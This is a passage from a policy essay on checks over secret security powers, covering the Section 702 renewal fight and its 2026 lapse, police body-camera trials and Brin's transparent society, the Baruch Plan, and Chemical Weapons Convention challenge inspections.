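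A search is improper if it breaks the rule requiring a reasonable likelihood of finding foreign intelligence. The 278,000 improper searches included searches for people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but government lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection. Many improper searches were probably careless rather than malicious. But an agent who can look up thousands of political donors without asking anyone could also do so maliciously, and at first the log would look much the same.

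In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. It required a supervisor or FBI lawyer to approve each search of the collected data for information about an American, and the Justice Department to audit each search afterwards. The number of searches fell by 90 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Much of an earlier fall, before the law, came after the FBI changed its systems so that agents no longer searched the data by default. By the government's count, 98.5 per cent of searches from April to November 2024 followed the rules. At that rate, about 110 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules.

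Despite this improvement, searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the staff report. Officials also told the staff that agents were avoiding searches because of paperwork, audits and fear of punishment for a mistake. FBI officials had similar fears when they handled the Moussaoui request in 2001. Part of the fall in searches may therefore come from agents skipping searches they should have made, though the staff did not identify any attack that resulted.

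The counts also leave out unlogged searches. An agent may lawfully search for a foreign target's messages and then filter them to show only those exchanged with one American. He then reads that American's messages, but if the system does not treat the filter as a search, it requires no approval or written reason and keeps no record. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to such tools in a ruling that the government has kept secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the FBI director's claim of more than 99 per cent compliance therefore means little.

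The Board's staff thought an earlier FBI filter probably posed minimal privacy risk, because its results mostly overlapped with those of the search the agent had already made. That is a reasonable point about how much an agent could see, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know whose messages the agent was looking for.

### From the failed renewals to the lapse

The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. In March the court approved the programme for another year. Collection could continue until that approval ran out, even if the law expired first, so Congress was under less pressure to agree. The Daily Signal's *Congress Battles Over Spy Powers* reports that Congress passed two short extensions in April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029 without a warrant requirement. It put the renewal in a bill that also banned the central bank from issuing a digital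 currency.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Three days later Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would not support an extension that week unless Trump reversed the choice (Bloomberg Government, *Jeffries Links Spy Powers Rejection to Trump’s Pulte Choice*, 2026).

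On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198. According to Locke Step, Democrats objected to Pulte, while 19 Republicans objected to the lack of a warrant requirement. If a simple majority was enough, the extension would have passed had those 19 voted for it, so distrust of Pulte was not the only cause. Trump then nominated Jay Clayton, a lawyer more acceptable to both parties, as the permanent director. But the House had already left Washington, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

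Trump did not give way at once after the lapse. On 17 June he held back Clayton's nomination, kept Pulte, and demanded that any renewal include the SAVE Act, a bill on voting rules (The Intercept's *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum* (2026)). Clayton got his confirmation hearing in mid-July and later took office. By then, little urgency remained in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026).

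Collection continued because the law lets existing court orders and instructions to companies run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the companies keep their protection from lawsuits and that the court can still punish those that refuse to comply. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as 17 March 2027.

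After Democrats won both chambers in November, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, urged Republicans to renew it before January, arguing that the new Congress would pass a very different law. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. The Attorney General, the CIA director and Clayton wrote that delay would put lives at risk. Twenty-seven civil liberties groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, where members who wanted a vote on warrants could do little except oppose the whole bill.

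In the middle of that month Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept's report of 20 November. He argued that Congress still had to act soon, before internet companies began refusing to comply. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), nobody had decided by 18 November whether to include the renewal in the defence bill. Congressional leaders had still not released the bill's final text in early December.

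### Whether the sunset clause worked

The expiry date gave Congress power it would not otherwise have had. The agencies accepted closer auditing in 2024, when they needed a renewal, and in 2026 legislators who distrusted Pulte could refuse to extend a secret power while he was in charge of it. They could do this by withholding their votes, without having to prove that he would abuse the power or find a majority for a new law. An expiry date is a useful check on a security agency that works in secret, because it lets outsiders act on distrust before they have evidence.

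The need for renewal is a blunt check, though. It could not separate the collection of foreigners' messages, which most members of Congress supported, from searches of those messages for information about Americans, which many did not. Agencies can also bargain during a renewal. In 2024 they won the right to collect intelligence on drug trafficking and to compel help from more kinds of companies. In 2026 the president used the renewal to press for an unrelated voting law.

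The nine months of further collection made the lapse less dangerous, but also removed much of the pressure on the executive to compromise. The English Parliament hesitated to cut off the king's money while his troops were in the field, whereas Congress could threaten to let the law expire without risking an attack, because the intelligence would keep coming. A government that gets its yearly approval just before the law expires can keep collecting for almost another year.

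So far the lapse seems to have done little harm to security. Clayton was asking for a renewal, so he had every reason to report a loss if there had been one. But his statement covers the volume of messages, and a small loss of volume could include an important source. More important, the agencies have not yet had to work without the programme. If the orders expire in March with no new law, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for surveillance inside the United States. In 2025 Section 702 had about 1,400 times as many targets as there were approved applications for such orders, and many of those targets would not meet the legal test for an individual order.

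The senators who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order might help the government detect a plot it would otherwise miss. It would also let the executive replace a power that Congress had allowed to end, and do so under fewer of the limits Congress had attached to it.

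Outsiders can hardly tell how much is at stake, because the people who hold the evidence choose what to publish. Agencies declassify accounts of plots they stopped but leave out the details that would show whether another method would have worked. News of abuse comes out late, or only when someone goes to court. In March, the Cato Institute (2026) needed a judge's order to make the FBI process 28 pages about breaches of the rules. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government also missed a legal deadline of 13 September to declassify the ruling on filters. Some members of Congress can read that ruling, but they cannot tell voters what is in it.

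The history of the telephone records suggests that independent review is a partial remedy, since a board with access to the files and no stake in the programme could test the agencies' claims one by one. The Board needs three of its five members to issue findings as a body. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, who had dissented from the call for court approval in 2023. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the resulting doubts about the staff report. The report's examples may all be accurate, but no independent majority has checked them as the Board checked the 12 cases in 2014.

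## Police body cameras and the idea of a transparent society

The public cannot easily test what American agencies say about Section 702, because the agencies hold the evidence. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposed correcting this kind of imbalance by letting citizens watch officials as closely as officials watch them. No country has tried this in full, but many police departments have put cameras on their officers, and researchers have run randomized trials to see whether the cameras change how officers behave.

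### Two cities full of cameras

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book, Brin imagines two cities with a camera on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, the cameras send pictures only to the police. In the second, homes stay private, but anyone can use a wristwatch to see the picture from any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Citizens can therefore check that officers in the control room are looking only for violent crime. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter takes care to respect his rights because she knows that many people may be watching.

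Brin thinks people will have to choose between these cities. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, and he expects the police, the rich and some criminals to use them whatever the law says, so a ban would mostly keep them from everyone else. He also thinks openness can protect privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant seldom stare at each other, because other people would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch unseen. The analogy works for people in the same room, but someone whose records are being searched cannot see the analyst searching a database in another city.

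Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, built wearable cameras so that people could film those who watch them. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) named the practice from the French words for "below" and "to watch". In 2001 they took such cameras into shops and streets in a Canadian city to see how people who film the public react to being filmed. They observed that many large stores forbid customers to take photographs but post no sign saying so. Mann later coined the word "McVeillance" for surveillance by an organization that stops people from filming it, according to the University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*.

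Their best-known example of sousveillance is George Holliday's 1991 videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a motorist. The tape was about as clear as video evidence can be, yet a state jury convicted none of the officers. Federal prosecutors had to bring a second case to convict two of them in 1993.

### Equal visibility and unequal power

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argued in *Privacy and Power* (2008) that Brin overlooked differences in power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. If you learn the officer's name, you can do nothing comparable. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them.

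Suppose, as an illustration, that someone with power p who learns I facts gains I^p, and that a citizen has a power of 1 and the police a power of 2. If each learns 10 facts about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the police gain 100. If each learns 20, they gain 20 and 400. Doubling the openness on both sides doubles the ratio of the police's gain to the citizen's, from 10 to 20. Schneier therefore wants openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people.

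In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin points out that secrets are also worth more to the powerful. He asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to expose, and expects the powerful to exempt themselves. He argues that citizens can also increase their own power by joining campaign groups, and that a society can set its elites against each other, as when regulators confront large companies. He also says judges throw out the arrests of people who record the police "every time", though he gives no count.

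The two men disagree less than they seem to, since both want citizens to record the police. Brin is right that a rule exposing only the powerful needs someone to enforce it against them. But his remedies also rely on judges, regulators and campaign groups, which work best in a state that already tolerates opposition.

Schneier describes the case of Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005, when he was 17. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interview on a music player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors reduced their offer from 15 years in prison to seven, and the detective was charged with perjury. Crespo was guilty of the shooting, so sympathy for him hardly explains the result. The recording mattered because the police did not control it and his lawyers could put it before a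 court.

### What happened when officers wore cameras

A body camera tests only part of Brin's idea. It faces the citizen and the police department normally keeps the footage, so it is closer to his first city than his second. But it also records what the officer says and does, which someone may watch later.

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomized trial, which took place in Rialto, a California city of about 100,000 people. The trial randomly assigned 988 shifts over a year, 489 with cameras and 499 without. All 54 front-line officers took part. On shifts with cameras, they had to record nearly every encounter and tell people they were doing so. Officers used force in 8 incidents on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without.

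The rate without cameras was therefore about twice as high, but 25 incidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The estimate was 2.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.91 to 4.78. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so this result alone does not rule out chance. A second calculation, using incidents per 1,000 contacts with the public, did find a statistically significant difference.

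Complaints against Rialto police fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. Two of those three concerned shifts with cameras and one a shift without, so the random assignment gives no evidence that the cameras caused the fall. The same officers worked both kinds of shift and may have carried better habits from one to the other. Something else in the department may also have changed that year. One of the researchers, Farrar, worked for the Rialto police, which doesn't make the figures wrong but was a good reason to repeat the trial elsewhere.

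*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, compared 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, who received cameras with 1,035 who did not. The researchers published their analysis plan before they had the results, and two teams did the calculations separately. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are compatible with anything from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. They also received 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41. Neither difference was statistically significant.

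On the same scale, the difference between Rialto's shifts with and without cameras would amount to about 18 use-of-force incidents a year among 54 officers, or roughly 330 per 1,000 officers. That is far outside the Washington range. The comparison is rough, because departments define and record force differently, but it suggests that Rialto's result was partly luck or depended on something local.

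Results from other trials vary. In Las Vegas, Braga, Sousa and colleagues found that officers with cameras generated fewer complaints and reports of force, but made more arrests and issued more citations. In Phoenix, complaints fell while recorded use of force rose, according to CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a Justice Department summary of trials.

| City | Use of force with cameras | Complaints with cameras |
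|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 8 incidents, against 17 without | 2, against 1 without |
| Washington | 74 more per 1,000 officers a year, not significant | 57 more per 1,000 officers a year, not significant |
| Las Vegas | Fewer reports | Fewer |
| Phoenix | More reports | Fewer |

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, reviewed 30 studies and found no clear or consistent effect on most behaviour. They were uncertain whether cameras reduce the use of force. Complaints can fall, but they could not tell whether officers were treating people better or people were just less likely to complain. Research has since spread to other jobs, but *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, a trial plan published in 2026, notes that these studies have seldom used random assignment.

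### Who controls the recording

Officers who can choose when to turn on their cameras may leave them off when they expect to misbehave. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) reports that Lum suggested limiting that choice. This is sensible, but officers' discretion does not explain why the results in Rialto and Washington differed. Both departments told officers to record almost all their dealings with the public, and the Washington researchers found that officers mostly complied.

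Spillover between officers is another possible explanation. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) studied complaints in a trial across several police forces and found, according to the Oregon Knowledge Bank's summary, that the cameras' effect carried over to shifts without them. If that happened in Washington, comparing officers with and without cameras would miss the effect. But force and complaints there did not change for either group after the cameras arrived. Washington also had many street cameras and bystanders with phones, so one more camera may have made little difference. The Washington researchers looked at incidents at night, when fewer other people are filming, and still found no effect.

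Force is also hard to measure because the counts in both cities came from officers' own reports. A camera might make an officer report a shove that he would otherwise have left out. Recorded force could then rise while actual force fell, which might explain the results in Phoenix. Yokum and colleagues doubt that changes in reporting hid a large effect in Washington.

How a department handles footage may matter more than whether the footage exists, though none of these trials set out to test this. In Rialto the cameras uploaded their video automatically at the end of each shift, and the researchers had full access. Another department could let its officers delete recordings, or refuse to show them to anyone outside. Suppose a camera has a 95 per cent chance of recording an abuse, the department has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the footage, an outsider has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining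 it, and the officer then has a 30 per cent chance of being punished. With these invented figures, an abuse leads to punishment about 5 per cent of the time. Perfect recording would raise this only to 5.4 per cent, while doubling the outsider's chance of obtaining the footage would raise it to about 10 per cent.

An officer who understands these odds has little reason to fear the camera. A recording becomes a check on police when someone independent can obtain it and act on it. The same is true of the rules on surveillance. Irandoost (2026), in *Britain’s Surveillance State Needs Public Accountability*, argues that citizens need institutional access as well as knowledge to challenge surveillance powers before they become routine.

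### Filming immigration agents

A bystander's phone comes closer to Brin's second city than a body camera does, because the agency being filmed does not hold the recording. In 2025, people across the United States began filming federal immigration agents. That July, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, described videotaping agents during operations as a form of violence against them. American courts have generally treated filming officers in public as protected speech, but an agent can still detain the person filming before a judge decides whether the detention was legal.

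On 24 January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached the agents with a handgun. Bystanders' videos showed a phone in his hand and appeared to show an agent removing his gun before the first shot. The public could compare the official account with the videos within hours. But Minnesota's state investigators said they had a judge's warrant and federal officers still kept them away from the scene. The videos could not replace physical evidence or the agents' testimony.

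A federal judge in Chicago had more success for a time. In October 2025 Sara Ellis, who was hearing a case about force against protesters and journalists, ordered immigration agents to wear body cameras and switch them on. In November she found that video contradicted parts of the government's account, and that a senior Border Patrol commander had lied when he said a rock hit him before he threw tear gas. She issued an order limiting the agents' use of force, but an appeals court suspended it as too broad. Ellis could demand the recordings and issue an order based on what they showed, which few bystanders can do.

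Residents can also object to the cameras that watch them. Many American towns rent cameras from Flock Safety, whose network reads the licence plates of passing cars. In August 2025 Evanston, Illinois, decided to end its contract after a state audit found that the company had given a federal border agency access to Illinois data. Other towns have also dropped the cameras. A town council can do this without proving that anyone misused a particular search, much as Congress could let Section 702 lapse. The town then loses whatever help the cameras gave in solving crimes, and a neighbouring town's cameras may still record the same drivers.

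Artificial intelligence makes Brin's bargain less equal than it looked in 1998. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, observes that London has cameras everywhere but few people watching what they record. Software can now review the footage and combine it with purchased data. In Brin's second city, a citizen could use a wristwatch to view one street at a time, while a government with enough computers could watch every street and keep a record of what it saw. Journalists and campaign groups can use the same software, but they cannot arrest anyone based on what they find.

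### What a guardian could show

An institution that prevents mass killing could not open its control room to everyone. If the four people in the warehouse could watch it on their phones, they would know when officers were coming. Aum's leaders attacked after learning of a planned raid, but an earlier newspaper report had frightened the sect into destroying most of its nerve agent. Publicity can warn plotters or disrupt their plot, and a guardian can seldom be sure in advance which it will do.

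Much of a guardian's work would be safe to show. An attacker learns little from its legal powers, its total budget or the number of innocent people whose premises it searched in a year. The riskier material could go to different people at different times:

| Material | What an attacker could do with it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, yearly counts of searches and errors | Very little | The public, at once |
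| Video of officers searching a building | Warn accomplices | A judge at once, the public after a delay |
| Names of informants, gaps in coverage | Harm the informant or avoid detection | A cleared inspector only |

Even yearly counts can reveal something if the guardian works in a small area and carries out only a few searches.

By Kaplan's estimates, a two-year delay before release would outlast about 97 per cent of ordinary terrorist plots. Detection methods can stay useful for much longer, so officials would still need to remove some details about them, and an outsider would have to check that they had removed nothing else. The law would also have to let victims sue after the release, so that they do not run out of time as Carter Page did.

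Someone other than the guardian should also hold the recording during the delay. The guardian could send an encrypted copy to a court on the day of the search. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from the video that would no longer match if anyone edited it. The code would reveal nothing about the operation, but it would let outsiders detect tampering later. To find searches that officers never recorded, an inspector would also have to compare the recordings with duty rosters and vehicle logs.

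Delayed disclosure punishes abuse more reliably than it prevents it. A government that has taken control of the courts can cancel the release. Even an ordinary government may miss the date, as the American government did with the surveillance court's secret ruling in 2026. And if the security institution lets a catastrophe happen, a video released two years later may explain the failure to any survivors, but it can't protect the people who were harmed.

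### Dissent when everyone can see everyone

Brin's second city would help citizens resist a government, because both groups in Weingast's game could see the same video on the same day and more easily agree that the sovereign had broken a rule. But the groups also have to plan their resistance, and a sovereign who can watch them planning can arrest the organizers before anyone else joins. Ball imagines a government doing this to a protest by matching anonymous accounts to real names and sending AI-run personas into private chat groups. A right to watch the officials doing it would do little to help people already in custody.

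Neighbours can suppress dissent as well. Readers who commented on Schneier's essay pointed out that a gay person or an atheist in a hostile town has far more to lose from openness than the majority does. Openness exposes everyone's secrets, but only the minority's are dangerous to admit. Brin hopes people will learn to leave each other alone, as diners in a restaurant do. They may, but minorities would be exposed before anyone knew whether he was right.

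Dissenters would fare better if only officials were visible, as Schneier prefers, but a security institution also has to find plotters who look like private citizens. Brin's version would not help much with this, because it keeps cameras out of homes, where somebody could grow a pathogen. Putting cameras in homes would give officials roughly the view that Bostrom's freedom tag provides. If everyone could watch those cameras too, anyone who wanted to copy a weapon could see how to make it. A society facing an easily made weapon would therefore have to keep some footage from the public and trust somebody to decide which.

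## International weapons inspectors: the Baruch Plan and challenge inspections

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its military plants may show an enemy where to bomb, but if it keeps them out, other countries cannot tell whether it is making forbidden weapons. Bostrom assumes that this problem can be solved when he argues for stronger global governance. In 1946 the United States proposed an atomic authority whose punishments no state could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Nearly every country has since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and gives its inspectors much narrower powers.

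### The authority that Baruch proposed

In March 1946 a group of American consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone could not stop states from making atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the group's alternative, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could operate civilian reactors under its licence. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

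Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, but the Authority would still manage or own every activity that threatened world security. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained how ownership would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could run plants for these activities, finding one in a state's hands would be enough to establish an offence, which Baruch called an "unambiguous danger signal". Inspectors would not have to work out what each plant was really for, as they would if states could run them for peaceful purposes.

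He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters, arguing that "the bomb does not wait upon debate."

His own figures do not quite support this argument. He thought a state that seized a plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or much less if it had prepared in secret. If it needed 12 months, the Council could debate for a month and still have 11 left to act. The better reason to abolish the veto was that a permanent member could use it to protect itself indefinitely, however much warning the others had.

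Baruch said much less about what would restrain the Authority. He left its limits to a future charter and described no court or vote through which a state could contest its decisions. One safeguard came from the earlier plan, which spread the plants among many countries so that no single state would have them all if the system collapsed. But this also put a plant within reach of each host government, and the seizure of a plant was the danger Baruch thought called for swift punishment.

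### Why each side feared the other's control

Soviet leaders expected the United States to dominate the Authority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American". Inspectors might also reveal the locations of Soviet atomic plants to an enemy who wanted to bomb the plants before they produced a weapon.

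The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. The plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early, while the United States would give up its bombs only after the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

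Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June that put the early risk on the United States:

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | A survey of uranium and thorium | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Run by the Authority | Left to states |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the Council's veto kept |
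| Who would lose most if the process stopped early | The Soviet Union | The United States |

The Americans would not disarm first. They had sent most of their soldiers home and, according to a history published by the Energy Department's OSTI, believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. Even talking was risky, because they had fewer than 20 atomic bombs as late as 1947 and did not want the Soviet Union to know.

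In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The two governments publicly agreed on having inspectors, but each wanted them under a body it could trust. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the commission adopted the plan on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. The vote suggests that the Soviet fear was reasonable, since a body that decided by majority would have outvoted the Soviet Union and Poland ten to two.

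Historians disagree about how serious either side was. Some think Baruch hardened the plan to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, while others think he designed it as propaganda. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister carefully went over the wording of Soviet proposals, but notes that this does not show they wanted an agreement. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

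Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, though they mention a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in autumn 1945. They also doubt that the veto mattered much, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and other countries could threaten war without a UN vote. The failure is strong evidence that two hostile powers will not hand their most important weapon to a body that one of them expects to control. It is weaker evidence about states that trust each other more, or about a weapon they value less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who propose inspectorates for artificial intelligence also tend to draw cautionary lessons from the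 plan's failure.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons but lets owners keep their factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the sites that states declare. Article IX of the treaty (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at sites that the other member might be hiding.

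The requesting state writes simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. It must name the site and the rule it suspects the other state of breaking, and supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts assembling a team, which may not include nationals of either state.

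The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members (31) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can take part in the decision.

Most of the later deadlines run from the team's arrival at an agreed airport or border crossing. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, sets them for a site that the state has not declared:

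| Hours from the team's arrival | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 after | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 after | The state brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 after | The state gives the team access inside |
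| 192 after | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the area the team will inspect. The requesting state draws it at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose a different line, but that line must enclose the whole requested area. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's line becomes final, but that state must still give the team access to the area originally requested.

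While this argument continues, inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Sampling could be valuable even after a clean-up, since the soil near Aum's compound held traces of sarin about three months after a spill.

The timetable still gives a cheating state some chances to remove evidence. With the minimum notice, 24 hours can pass between the warning and the first record of vehicles leaving, and for the next 24 hours the state may keep that record itself. Inspectors also have no right to search people or private cars as they leave. Under these rules, a government probably could not remove a production line, but it might get rid of documents or a few flasks.

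### Protecting other secrets

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the state negotiate what the team can see, an arrangement called managed access. The state may remove papers from desks, log off computers and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty, which keeps a company's recipes secret. But if it hides something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the object is unrelated to chemical weapons, such as by lifting part of a cover.

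It may also limit the team to a number of buildings that the inspectors choose at random. Suppose a site has 40 buildings, three contain evidence, and the team may enter ten. The chance of picking at least one of the three is about 59 per cent. If only one building contains evidence, the chance is 25 per cent. Managed access therefore protects legitimate secrets but makes violations harder to detect, especially when all the evidence is in one place.

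Governments must allow the greatest access they can, taking account of their constitutional rules on searches, but they may not use those rules to conceal a violation. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) told companies that if officials obtained a criminal warrant, its terms might affect the inspection.

Within 20 days of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft report and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The OPCW must record in the final report how much access the state gave. The Council then decides whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. If the requesting state did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

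### Proceeding unless blocked

A guardian needs time to recognize a threat (r), get permission (p) and act (a), which an earlier section added up as r + p + a. If the guardian prepares while the overseers decide, the total falls to r plus the longer of p and a. Suppose the Council takes 12 hours to decide and the team needs 20 to assemble and travel. The team would arrive after 32 hours if it waited for approval, but after 20 if it set out at once. Article IX requires this overlap. Preparations start as soon as the request is complete, and the Council's deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process".

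Under the rule, delay also helps an inspection's supporters instead of its opponents. Article IX gives opponents 12 hours to find 31 votes among the 41 members to stop an inspection. It goes ahead if 11 members vote against stopping it, abstain or fail to answer. If the treaty instead required 31 votes to approve an inspection, the same 11 could prevent it by staying away from the meeting, or by putting off their votes while they asked for more information or waited for instructions from home.

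A default of this kind makes it easier to start an unjustified inspection, so it suits actions that do little harm if mistaken and can be called off midway. Managed access and the later review for abuse limit the harm of a mistaken inspection. The same default would be a terrible rule for a nuclear strike. For the warehouse, officers could set out while a duty judge read their request and enter unless the judge objected before they arrived, though this would help only if a judge was awake to read it.

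### Why nobody has asked for one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. The rule that makes inspections fast has therefore never been tested in a real case, and the Council has never had to decide whether to stop an inspection.

Deterrence may explain part of this, since a state that expects inspectors within days has a reason not to keep a secret stockpile. It cannot explain Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. A week after an attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Inspectors could have checked that site before anyone bombed it.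 An inspection would have done less to protect Syrians from the next attack, because inspectors can report a weapon but cannot take it away by force.

Governments may also fear that an inspection will find nothing. That result would help a guilty state claim to be innocent, and the requesting state would have revealed some of its intelligence to get the inspection. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of a site that its accuser would rather not open.

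These fears can deter a government from requesting an inspection even when its suspicion is strong. Let q be the chance that inspectors find proof, G the benefit of finding it, L the loss from an empty result and R the expected harm from retaliation. A government gains from a request only if qG > (1 − q)L + R. If G and L are equal and R is zero, it must be more than 50 per cent sure that the inspectors will find proof. If R is instead a fifth of G, it must be more than 60 per cent sure. The chance of finding proof is lower than the chance that the state is guilty, because the state may have five days after the notice to clean up before the team enters.

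Softer methods may be enough for smaller doubts. Article IX asks states to consult each other first whenever possible, and a state that receives a question must answer within ten days. These quiet exchanges may have settled many suspicions, but outsiders cannot count the ones that stayed private. However, Cuba's accusation that the United States broke the Convention at its Guantanamo Bay base remained unresolved, and neither side used the procedure. In Syria, the government did not give access to the team identifying who had used chemical weapons, according to an OPCW decision quoted by HSToday.

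Governments probably did not request challenge inspections in most ordinary cases because softer methods were enough. Fear of finding nothing or of retaliation better explains why they did not request them in serious cases. The Council's power to block an inspection explains little, because Syria's allies would have needed 31 votes to use it and no government requested an inspection for them to block. Some officials and analysts have warned that challenge inspections will eventually stop deterring violations if governments never request them.

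### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, can demand a special inspection of a suspicious site without waiting for one member state to accuse another. Hans Blix did so in February 1993, the first time the agency had demanded one at an undeclared site.

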